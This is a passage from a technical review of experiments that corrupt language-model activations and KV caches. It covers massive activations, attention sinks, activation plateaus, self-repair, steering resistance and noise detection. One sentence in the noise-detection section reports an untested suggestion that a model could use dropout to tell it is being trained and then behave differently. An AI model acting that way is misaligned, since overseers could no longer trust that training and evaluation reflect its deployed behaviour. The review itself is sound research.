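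Some designers add a zero key on purpose. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that ordinary softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Its remedy uses Softmax1, a variant that adds 1 to the denominator. This is equivalent to adding a key with a score of zero and a zero value.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues report the clearest measured case of a model that depends on the size of some values rather than on information they carry about the input. In the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B, the median size of a value was about 0.2, but the largest was 2,622. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short text's hidden states were this extreme. They were always entries 1,415 and 2,533 of the vector, and they appeared only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

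These massive activations appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also barely vary with the input. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while for ordinary entries the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The researchers then overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and left the rest of each vector alone. Setting them to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting each one to its average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm.

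Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table below shows perplexities, all measured on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The two LLaMA2 rows are from Sun, Chen and colleagues, and the rest are from Owen and colleagues.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
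|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Substituting the average does no harm in any of these models, while substituting zeros is disastrous in some. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would break. Models whose values rise and fall abruptly tend to be harmed more, but there are exceptions.

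Small models can depend on massive activations too. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, compared with 63.7% when they zeroed four random activations. Zeroing the largest four also reduced the share of predictions that survived small, deliberately harmful changes to the input from 59.4% to 2.0%. They take this as evidence that massive activations make a model robust, although a badly damaged model might change its predictions easily for other reasons.

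### Why the average works and zero doesn't

Normalisation explains much of the difference. In a simplified hidden state of 4,096 numbers, suppose one entry is 2,500, one is −1,500, and the rest are 0.5 in size. RMSNorm divides everything by about 46, so the two big entries become roughly 55 and −33 and the others shrink to about 0.01 in size. The normalised vector is almost the same whatever the small entries are, so it carries almost no information about the input. Setting the two big entries to zero reduces the divisor to 0.5, and the small entries become about 1 in size, some 90 times larger than before. Later blocks then receive a vector that varies with the input.

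Measurements are consistent with the arithmetic. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that once massive activations appear in Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of the tokens that have them point in nearly the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state has nearly the same direction and length across different texts.

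Attention uses this fixed vector. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it means, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors. A head that gives a sink most of its weight therefore adds very little to the residual stream, which is as close as ordinary softmax can get to attending to nothing. If an experimenter zeroes the massive activations, the sink's key changes, and the weight has to go to tokens with larger value vectors. Many heads would then mix in information that they normally leave out. According to a 2025 study by Barbero and colleagues, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, the purpose of sinks is to prevent such over-mixing.

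The sink depends on these entries being large compared with the rest of the vector, because their relative size makes the fixed direction they supply dominate. If you halved the entire hidden state, the normalised copy would stay the same and so would the sink.

The hidden state's overall length probably matters too, because each block adds its output to the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the massive entries last because most blocks change them by amounts hundreds of times smaller than the entries themselves. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of the same size and the opposite sign. Halving the hidden state would barely change what a cancelling block adds, because the block's input is normalised. An entry cut from 2,500 to 1,250 would therefore end up near −1,250 instead of near zero.

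The first token becomes a sink almost regardless of what it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item of seven models at the start of a text, and more than 98% of the items developed massive activations in every model. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention always applies the same fixed calculation to it. That calculation turns a zero embedding into zero, so no massive activation could form. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger to a single number in the input of one MLP. That number has to exceed a certain size.

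### Models can do without massive activations

Training can also supply the fixed vector through an extra learned key and value in each attention head. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model this way, and it performed as well as the standard model without developing massive activations. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, has learned sinks built in, and Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it either. Owen and colleagues report that this approach doesn't always prevent massive activations, but where it does, the result supports the view that the model was using them as a constant.

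Sinks don't strictly need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. Adding a second normalisation after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks barely changed and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another modification that suppresses massive activations but leaves sinks in place.

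The evidence conflicts on whether models perform worse without RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each number separately, so that a large entry can't shrink the others. Qiu and colleagues made the same replacement, and massive activations disappeared both times. The first team saw no drop in quality, while the second saw the model's loss rise by 0.259, which corresponds to a perplexity about 30% higher. The learning rate may explain some of this difference. The second team's standard model used a rate of 0.0043, at which Dynamic Tanh failed to train, while the first team's baseline used 0.0003.

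Qiu and colleagues also found a related kind of outlier that appears at nearly every token, including in GPT-OSS. One or a few fixed entries are always large, but their learned gains are tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. These entries therefore contribute almost nothing after normalisation, but they increase the divisor and so shrink everything else. For example, if the vector (2, −2, 2, −2) gains a fifth entry of 20, the four original numbers come out of RMSNorm at 0.22 in size. If the fifth entry is then set to zero, they come out at 1.12, about five times as large.

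Norm-matched noise at the first token should be as harmful as a zero there, and perhaps more so. It destroys the fixed direction that the attention sink depends on and leaves a random vector thousands of units long, which later blocks' updates are too small to correct. At most other tokens, neither corruption has this effect. An experimenter who corrupts whole hidden states, including the first token's, may therefore mistake the loss of a constant vector for the loss of information about the text.

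## How much damage to their activations do ordinary language models absorb?

At positions after the first token, language models tolerate a fair amount of random damage to a hidden state before their predictions change. Much smaller changes alter the predictions if they point in certain directions. The evidence in this section comes from ordinary models, which were not trained to reason in hidden vectors.

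### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gave GPT-2 small ten-token snippets of web text and changed one hidden state, at the last position after the first layer. He measured the effect on the next-token prediction by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q).

Here p is the probability the undisturbed model gives a token, q is the probability the disturbed model gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the probabilities don't change, KL is zero. Suppose the undisturbed model gives "Rome" 0.8 and some other word 0.2, and the disturbed model gives each of them 0.5. Then KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. In some tests Heimersheim treated a KL of 0.5 as the point where the output had clearly changed. In this example, the probability of "Rome" would have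 to fall to about 0.31 for KL to reach 0.5.

He applied random changes to real hidden states and to randomly generated starting vectors. The random vectors came from a normal distribution with the same average and pattern of variation as real hidden states, so they had roughly the usual length and direction, but no text had produced them.

KL stayed close to zero at first and then climbed when the starting vector was real, but it climbed immediately when the vector was random. The flat stretch around a real hidden state is called an activation plateau. In one version of the test, Heimersheim rotated the vector without changing its length, and KL barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Most of Mehrafarin and colleagues' patches also survived a rotation of about that size, although the two experiments have little else in common.

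In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. They measured how far they could push a vector before the hidden state after the last layer moved by 20 units. Again, they could push real hidden states the farthest.

### Error correction and its rivals

The hypothesis that models perform error correction led Heimersheim to look for plateaus. A hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but many researchers think the model represents thousands of features in it, each as its own direction. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 768 dimensions, so every active feature also produces a weak false reading on many others. A model that computes with such features needs a way to ignore weak readings.

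A threshold could explain why a real hidden state absorbs small random changes better than a random vector does. Suppose a later layer responds to a feature only if its reading is above 1. Heimersheim guesses that about 100 of some 20,000 features are active in a real hidden state. If the active ones have readings of 5 and the rest are near 0, a random change that shifts every reading by 0.3 has no effect. In a random starting vector, many readings may already be near 1, so the same shift would push some of them across the threshold.

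Other explanations also fit. Heimersheim concedes that the plateau result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely when given vectors no text would produce. Also, in any model that represents features as directions, however crowded those directions are, a small random change is nearly perpendicular to each of them and so barely changes the strength of any one feature. This would explain why real hidden states tolerate noise, but it doesn't by itself explain why random starting vectors don't.

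Attention could also produce something like a plateau, as Shinkle pointed out in a discussion of *Activation Plateaus* (2025), a follow-up study of where plateaus arise. If one of two positions scores 5 below the other, softmax gives it 0.7% of the attention. Lowering its score by another 3 reduces its share to 0.03%, which hardly changes the output, while raising its score by 5 instead increases its share to 50%. Attention could therefore produce this effect without a special mechanism for suppressing noise.

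Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether vectors assembled from the right kinds of parts also have plateaus. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called latents, and researchers hope they correspond to the model's own features. The team built artificial hidden states from latents that were about as rare as those in a real hidden state and had similar angles between them, but the plateaus were less pronounced than those around real hidden states. So a plateau seems to need more than a small number of active features, or else the latents aren't the features the model uses.

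Later work describes the plateaus as parts of larger stable regions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the output changes little inside such a region and sharply at its edge, and that the regions become better defined with more training and in larger models. A companion paper, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), covers models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the regions may correspond to differences in meaning. If that is right, a model tolerates noise because vectors within a region have the same meaning for its later layers.

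Damage that starts in the prompt text shows a similar pattern. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts and compared the resulting hidden states with those from the clean prompts. They then moved the clean hidden state towards the corrupted one in quarter steps and checked whether the answer's score changed linearly. The change was nearly linear after the first quarter step. After the full step, the deviation from linearity was roughly four to eight times larger for prompts where the model failed than for prompts where it still answered correctly. We would expect this if failures happen when a hidden state crosses the edge of a stable region, although Garg and Beck did not look for edges directly.

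### Errors of the same length can do very different harm

Heimersheim also reported that pushing a hidden state towards another real hidden state changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random vector. Giglemiani and colleagues got the same result. On average, the output changed most sharply after a push of about 21 units towards a real hidden state and about 26 towards a random vector. A typical hidden state was about 56 units long.

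Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from x towards y means adding a multiple of y − x, which subtracts part of x as well as adding part of y. They replaced y − x with the difference between two unrelated vectors, which leaves x in place. This did less damage, and real vectors now did about as much as random ones with matching statistics. Heimersheim added a note to his original post saying he had become less confident in the result on sensitive directions. The plateau result doesn't depend on that result.

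Subtracting part of an activation does more harm than adding a foreign vector of the same length. This fits a result by Lindsey (2024), cited by Giglemiani and colleagues. Removing an active SAE latent affected the model's performance much more than doubling it, although both changes move the hidden state equally far, in opposite directions.

The best-known dispute about perturbations of equal length concerns SAE errors. An SAE never reproduces a hidden state exactly. In 2024 Gurnee found that replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This puzzled researchers, because SAEs are trained partly to keep that distance small.

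Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the finding but argued that the random errors were an unfair standard. Those errors were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, while real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose, for illustration, that hidden states varied by 10 units along each of 10 directions and by 0.1 along each of the other 758. On average, an isotropic error would have only 1.3% of its squared length in the first 10 directions, while an error that varied like the hidden states would have more than 99% there.

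Lee and Heimersheim found that random errors with a realistic pattern of variation did roughly as much damage as SAE errors. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the damage was nearly the same for most SAEs, but at other layers the gap varied a good deal, and they did not explain why. This suggests that SAE errors are not especially damaging and that isotropic noise is unusually mild.

Another part of the answer may be that SAE errors aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the hidden state. An error that depends on the input can remove the same kind of information every time.

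End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its hidden state. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs' reconstructions tend to be further from the original hidden state than those of other SAEs, but change the predictions less. Similarly, in experiments that damaged text, Chan and colleagues found that replacement words chosen to raise the model's loss did more harm than random words in the same positions.

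So a model that withstands norm-matched noise may still be vulnerable to other errors of the same length, as Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations also suggested.

### Repairing a mistake takes the right direction

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that a disturbance has led to a wrong answer can be corrected by adding any vector of the right length to its activations. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, a model with 64 layers. They reworded multiple-choice questions and collected cases where the model answered the original correctly and the reworded version incorrectly. For each case, they computed a correction by taking the hidden state at the last position of the original prompt and subtracting the corresponding hidden state for the reworded prompt.

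Adding half of the correction at layer 54 repaired 51.4% of 72 such failures. Random vectors of the same length repaired 2.8%, and random vectors at right angles to the correction repaired 1.6%.

The comparison favours the real correction, though, because it moves the hidden state straight towards one known to give the right answer, and no other vector of that length could bring it as close. Another of their experiments removes this advantage. They paired rewordings of the same question, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and rotated the failed one's displacement partway towards the direction of the successful one's, keeping the hidden state just as far from the original. This corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% under random rotations of the same size. When they rotated a successful rewording's displacement towards a failed one's instead, 34.1%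 of the answers became wrong, compared with about 1.1% under random rotations.

The correction might still only push the model toward answering "B". To check, Hu and colleagues reordered the answer options in four ways and changed only the output of attention at layer 54. They compared each question's own correction with corrections from other questions, some of which had the same correct letter. For each question, all the vectors they compared had the same length to within 1%. The 37 failures came from 23 questions, and they tried each control four times per failure.

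| Vector added | Failures repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own correction | 16 of 37 | 43.2% |
| Donor with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 | 6.8% |
| Donor with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 | 2.7% |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 | 0% |

The donors with the same letter repaired a few answers, so letter information may account for a small part of the effect. Most of the effect seems specific to the question. However, there were only 37 failures, and several were versions of the same question.

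The result also applies only to failures. In an earlier test, Hu and colleagues applied corrections to all kinds of reworded questions, most of which the model already answered correctly, and found no clear benefit. Restoring the original vector can undo a helpful rewording as easily as a harmful one. After seeing this result, they changed their selection rule and fixed the new one before testing it on 250 new questions. In that test, each question's own correction repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random vectors repaired none in 108 attempts. The 37 failures in the table come from those 250 questions with reordered options, so they aren't an independent replication.

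The results showed no sign of a single direction that means "error". Of the 32 rewordings that failed under at least one order of the options, 28 failed under only one order, and Hu and colleagues had to compute a new correction for each order.

Depth matters as well as direction. Corrections of exactly the same length increased the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one by 0.02 when added at layer 40 and by 0.47 when added at layer 54. Length also matters to some extent. In 68% of pairs containing a failed and a successful rewording of the same question, the failed one had moved the hidden state further.

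### Models compensate for missing parts

Removing a component is a different sort of damage, and models often make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that other layers compensate when one layer is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this finding to several families of models. Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted or swapped middle layers and found that 72% to 95% of predictions stayed the same. Garg and Beck, who recount these results, call the compensation self-repair.

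Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the score for "Rome". If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5, which is called self-repair.

This can happen in several ways. A later head may supply the same information more strongly when the first head's contribution is missing. Some neurons normally subtract from an already strong prediction, and they subtract less if it becomes weaker. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that it explains part of the effect.

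They found that normalisation explains another part of the recovery. Suppose the final hidden state is (6, 8), where the first number is evidence for "Rome" and the second is everything else. Its length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the evidence 0.6. Removing an attention head that contributed (3, 2) leaves (3, 6), which has a length of about 6.7. Dividing by 10 would reduce the evidence to 0.3, but dividing by the new length gives 0.45. Rescaling therefore makes up about half of the loss without any other component changing what it does.

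Overlap between layers probably helps too. If a layer only refines an existing prediction, removing it or running it slightly too early does little harm. This would fit with Roll and colleagues finding no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of their larger model.

Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences, then tested whether it could cope with corrupted numbers in its input and disabled attention heads at the same time. Accuracy changed little even when they disabled all eight heads in one layer. This result is an average over the choice of layer, so one layer could still matter a lot.

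Because of self-repair, a model may use a component even if ablating it does no harm. A swap is less prone to this problem because the component still supplies a realistic vector, leaving no gap for the rest of the model to fill, although later components can still dilute the swap's effect.

### Damage that a model can report

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found that eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters can detect noise in their activations. This means that later layers don't remove the noise completely.

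Researchers showed each model two sentences and disturbed the outputs of attention and the MLP at every layer for the tokens of one sentence, using either Gaussian noise or dropout. Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. At p = 0.5, this turns a typical vector by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. The researchers then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy, and most were always right.

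A control tested whether the models would pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question was. Its questions were about the sentences' subject matter, for example which one was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions right. All eight models got at least 95% right over a wide range of dropout rates.

| Model | Highest rate at which the model could not yet locate the damage | Highest rate with at least 95% right on subject matter |
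|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 52% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 46% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 54% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 26% | 66% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36% | 86% |

These models could still answer after losing about half or more of the numbers in the damaged vectors. But the test was easy, because each word's embedding stayed intact in the residual stream and so the words were still available. The models could also use elimination, since the other sentence was undamaged. If it was about Rome, the damaged one had to be about animals. The table is therefore better evidence of how early the models register damage than of how much they can take on a demanding task.

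Disturbing only the first third of the layers made the damage slightly easier to locate, so any error correction by the later layers evidently doesn't remove all traces of it.

When models were given a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, none wrongly answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes, although it located the damage well when given two sentences to compare. Its earlier training checkpoints suggest that later training made it more likely to answer no when unsure.

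Telling the two kinds of damage apart was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as both kinds got stronger. Qwen3-32B was heavily biased towards the word "dropout". It answered "noise" only 4.4% of the time under the weakest noise and 14.5% under the strongest. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no bias and identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time.

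Dropout might push a model towards one label regardless of what the label means. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels on the two Qwen models, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. They also taught models the distinction with labelled examples in the prompt. Both Qwen models learned it less well when the labels were swapped, which again suggests that they connect the disturbances with the right words.

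How they do so is unknown. Going by the technical reports, the models were not exposed to either disturbance in training. A simple probe could probably separate dropout from noise, so it isn't surprising that the information is there, but that doesn't explain how the models connect it to words. Since dropout is a training technique, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model could use it to tell that it is being trained and behave differently. Their experiments don't test this, and many developers no longer use dropout.

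### Returning to the task under steering

Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction throughout its answer, which should make it harder to absorb than random noise. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. During the answer, they added the direction of an unrelated SAE latent to the hidden state of every token. They set the strength so that another language model rated the relevance of first attempts at about 30 out of 100 on average.

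Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself. When steered towards body positions, it began one explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100, against 0 for the first. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it leaves out any answer in which a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

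Reading its own irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so restarts don't show that the model detects the foreign vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

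It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering is still active. The relevant text it has just written accounts for some of this. Using 447 episodes of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues found that steered text scored 8.7 with nothing relevant before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. They take the gap between the last two scores as a sign of resistance that the preceding text doesn't fully explain. Selection may account for some of that gap, because an episode counts as a recovery only if the later attempt was better than the first.

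Some evidence suggests that specific internal components contribute to restarts. Setting 26 SAE latents to zero cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random latents of similar strength did not reduce it. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic had a much larger effect, raising the share to 31.7%.

The undamaged question may also help. McKenzie and colleagues describe the steering as acting on the tokens that the model generates, which would leave the keys and values stored for the question intact. The model could then still attend to the question at every step, however strongly its current hidden state pointed towards body positions.

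## What happens when the stored keys and values of earlier tokens are corrupted?

A model uses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, every time it generates a new token. Later layers can dilute or cancel damage to a hidden state, but the model never changes a stored key or value, so damage to the cache persists. This makes the cache a good place to test the effects of corruption. Experimenters can also corrupt keys and values separately to distinguish errors in where a head attends from errors in what it retrieves.

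The effect of the original corruption becomes harder to isolate as the answer gets longer. The model computes each new token's keys and values partly from the damaged ones, so errors spread to parts of the cache that the experimenter did not corrupt.

### An informal test on maths problems

*KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, an informal 2026 study by the blogger canarypwn, began with a bug that made SGLang, a program for running language models, fetch cached keys and values from the wrong places in memory. With the bug, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still solved about 75% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85% normally.

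canarypwn then corrupted the cache of Qwen2.5-7B on purpose, replacing a random share of its entries with Gaussian noise, zeros or entries from an unrelated prompt. The table shows how many of 100 GSM8K problems the model solved.

| Share of entries replaced | Gaussian noise | Zeros | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 2% | 2 | 75 | 86 |
| 5% | 0 | 71 | 83 |
| 10% | 2 | 62 | 81 |
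| 20% | 3 | 36 | 63 |
| 30% | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With only 100 problems, a score near 87 is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the 86 in the last column is not evidence of harm. The drop under noise is far too large to be due to chance.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 66 problems with its cache intact and none when noise replaced 2% of the entries. Model size mattered more for the other corruptions. When zeros replaced 2% of the entries, the retention ratio (performance under corruption divided by undisturbed performance) was 86% for the larger model and 59% for the smaller one. When entries from an unrelated prompt replaced 30%, the ratios were 57% and 11%.

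canarypwn suggests that training teaches attention to ignore irrelevant text, so it can also ignore cache entries from an irrelevant prompt, but not vectors that look nothing like real ones. That fits the softmax arithmetic, in which zero keys dilute attention and large random keys capture it.

The write-up doesn't give the scale of the noise. If each number were drawn from a standard normal distribution, a vector of 128 numbers would be about 11 units long, whatever the length of the real vector. Noise much longer than the real keys could cause damage through its length alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or direction mattered.

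The write-up also doesn't make clear whether the damage built up from step to step. It probably didn't, because if the program had permanently replaced a fresh 30% of the entries at every step, less than 3% of the original cache would have been left after ten steps, and the model could hardly have solved half the problems.

canarypwn also applied noise to one group of layers at a time. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

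| Layers damaged | 1% noise | 2% noise | 4% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 71 | 64 | 51 |
| 7–13 | 79 | 51 | 20 |
| 14–20 | 79 | 86 | 81 |
| 21–27 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| 0–13 | 44 | 10 | 4 |
| 14–27 | 34 | 4 | 1 |

From these figures, canarypwn concludes that the model reasons in layers 21 to 27 and that layers 14 to 20 are a largely redundant buffer. But the noise scale is unknown, and the difference may instead reflect the size of the noise relative to the keys. Typical vector lengths differ between layers, so the same noise could be relatively small in layers 14 to 20 and large in layers 21 to 27.

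Other evidence doesn't support a simple rule about depth. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated hardware faults and found that the accuracy of one model, Phi, was 82.5% with faults in the layer 8 cache and 73.3% with faults in the layer 9 cache. It also found that cache faults generally do less harm than faults in a model's weights.

### Rotating keys without changing their length

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of corrupting cached keys while leaving the values unchanged: rotating them, adding noise, and setting them to zero. Rotation preserves a key's length, so its effects can't come from a change in length.

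| Model and text | Corruption of keys | KL divergence | Drop in next-token accuracy | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Wikipedia | Added noise | 0.01 | 6.7% | +5.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, film reviews | Rotation | 0.57 | 16.7% | +130.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, news | Zeroing | 0.20 | 0.0% | −43.1% |

Rotation more than doubled GPT-2 Medium's perplexity, so changing a vector's direction can do harm even when its length is unchanged. But each row of the table uses a different model and text, so the table can't be used to rank the three corruptions. The accuracy drops are also one fifteenth and one sixth, which may mean the tests were very small. In another experiment, on a small model called DistilBERT, rotation had almost no effect at any strength.

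Replacing some of LLaMA-2's keys with zeros lowered its perplexity, which would normally indicate better predictions. Hossain and colleagues interpret the drop as a collapse into overconfident predictions. Perplexity alone can therefore be a misleading measure of damage to a cache.

### Noise and real keys at the same similarity

*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) made the most direct comparison between realistic and unrealistic replacements. Its aim was to find out whether one model could pass its cache to another instead of text.

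Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 200 questions, each about a short passage in its prompt. An answer counted as right if the correct phrase appeared in the first eight tokens the model generated. The model scored 66.5% with the full passage. It still scored 18.0% when a blank replaced the answer in the passage, because the rest of the text sometimes revealed the answer.

They then replaced the keys in the first layer, in the first two layers, and so on, leaving the keys in all later layers as the model had computed them. The realistic replacement for each key was its nearest neighbour among 6,000 keys that the same model had computed from other passages. The average cosine similarity between the original and the replacement was 0.822.

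For the unrealistic replacement, they added random noise to each key, with the strength set to give the same cosine. If x is the original and n is noise of the same typical length, the result is x + r·n, and its cosine with x is about

c = 1/√(1 + r²), which gives r = √(1/c² − 1).

For c = 0.822, r is about 0.69, which makes the new vector about 22% longer than the original, since √(1 + 0.69²) is about 1.22. So the two corruptions match in cosine but not quite in length. Deng and colleagues also relied on the formula for the noise and did not measure the resulting cosine.

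| Layers with replaced keys | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with nearest real keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 61.5% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 53.0% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 28 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Noise in one layer almost destroyed the model's ability to answer. Real keys did no harm in the first few layers, and the model kept most of its accuracy even with them in twelve layers. The rise to 74.5% amounts to 16 questions and could be chance. The extra 22% in length seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, although only a test with noise rescaled to the original length could rule that out.

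Deng and colleagues take the flat noise column as evidence that the damage doesn't build up across layers. That is hard to tell, because corrupting one layer had already cut accuracy to 3%, leaving little room for it to fall further. That one layer was also always the earliest. In a small side test, they destroyed single layers of a cache that gave 18.0% accuracy when intact. Accuracy fell to zero when either of the first two layers was destroyed, but was 15.5% for layer 14 and 25.0% for layer 27. Noise in a single layer may therefore ruin accuracy only if it is in an early layer. This pattern is the reverse of canarypwn's result, in which the last layers were the most fragile.

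Each real key was the closest match among 6,000, so its content wasn't arbitrary, and in the early layers it may often have come from the same word or a similar one. The replacement affected only the keys, so the values still held information from the correct passage. The early part of the curve shows that the model tolerates near matches, which is a weaker result than tolerating any realistic vector.

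### Why a few degrees can matter

Even weak noise sharply lowered the model's score when Deng and colleagues added it throughout the cache. Without noise, the model scored 18.0% on the passage with the answer blanked out. Noise that left a cosine of 0.999 with the original cache reduced the score to 12.0%, and noise that left a cosine of 0.995, a turn of only about 6 degrees, reduced it to 0.5%. Since the answer was already missing, the noise must have kept the model from using the remaining text.

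The proposed explanation is that softmax makes keys compete for attention. Suppose two keys score 5.0 and 4.5, and no other key comes close. They get 62% and 38% of the attention. If noise lowers the higher score by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5, the shares are reversed and the head retrieves mostly the wrong value. If noise raises both scores by 0.5, the shares stay the same. The shares depend on the difference between scores, which a cosine averaged over the whole cache doesn't measure. This competition occurs in each of the model's 336 attention heads every time it generates a token.

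The model amplifies unrealistic errors more than realistic ones, but not by enough to account for the gap. An unrealistic displacement had about 1.5 times the effect of a realistic one of the same size.

If competition is the problem, damage to keys should lower accuracy more than damage to values. Noise in 13 of the 256 numbers stored for each token's keys cut accuracy from 18.0% to 1.8%, while the same noise in the values cut it only to 17.5%. However, the key damage also changed the cache far more, leaving a cosine of 0.961 compared with 0.9996 for the value damage. In another pair with more similar cosines, accuracy was higher with damaged keys (12.8% at 0.995) than with damaged values (2.8% at 0.998). Keys are therefore more fragile for a given number of damaged entries but not for a given change in cosine, which only partly supports the competition explanation.

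The explanation also predicts that hidden states in the residual stream tolerate larger errors, because the model doesn't feed them straight into a softmax. In preliminary runs that passed hidden states between models' contexts, the model could still use them at a cosine of about 0.90, though Deng and colleagues warn that these runs differed from the cache experiments in other ways. The prediction also fits the plateaus around GPT-2's hidden states, but Heimersheim disturbed only one position in one layer, whereas the cache noise affected every position in every layer.

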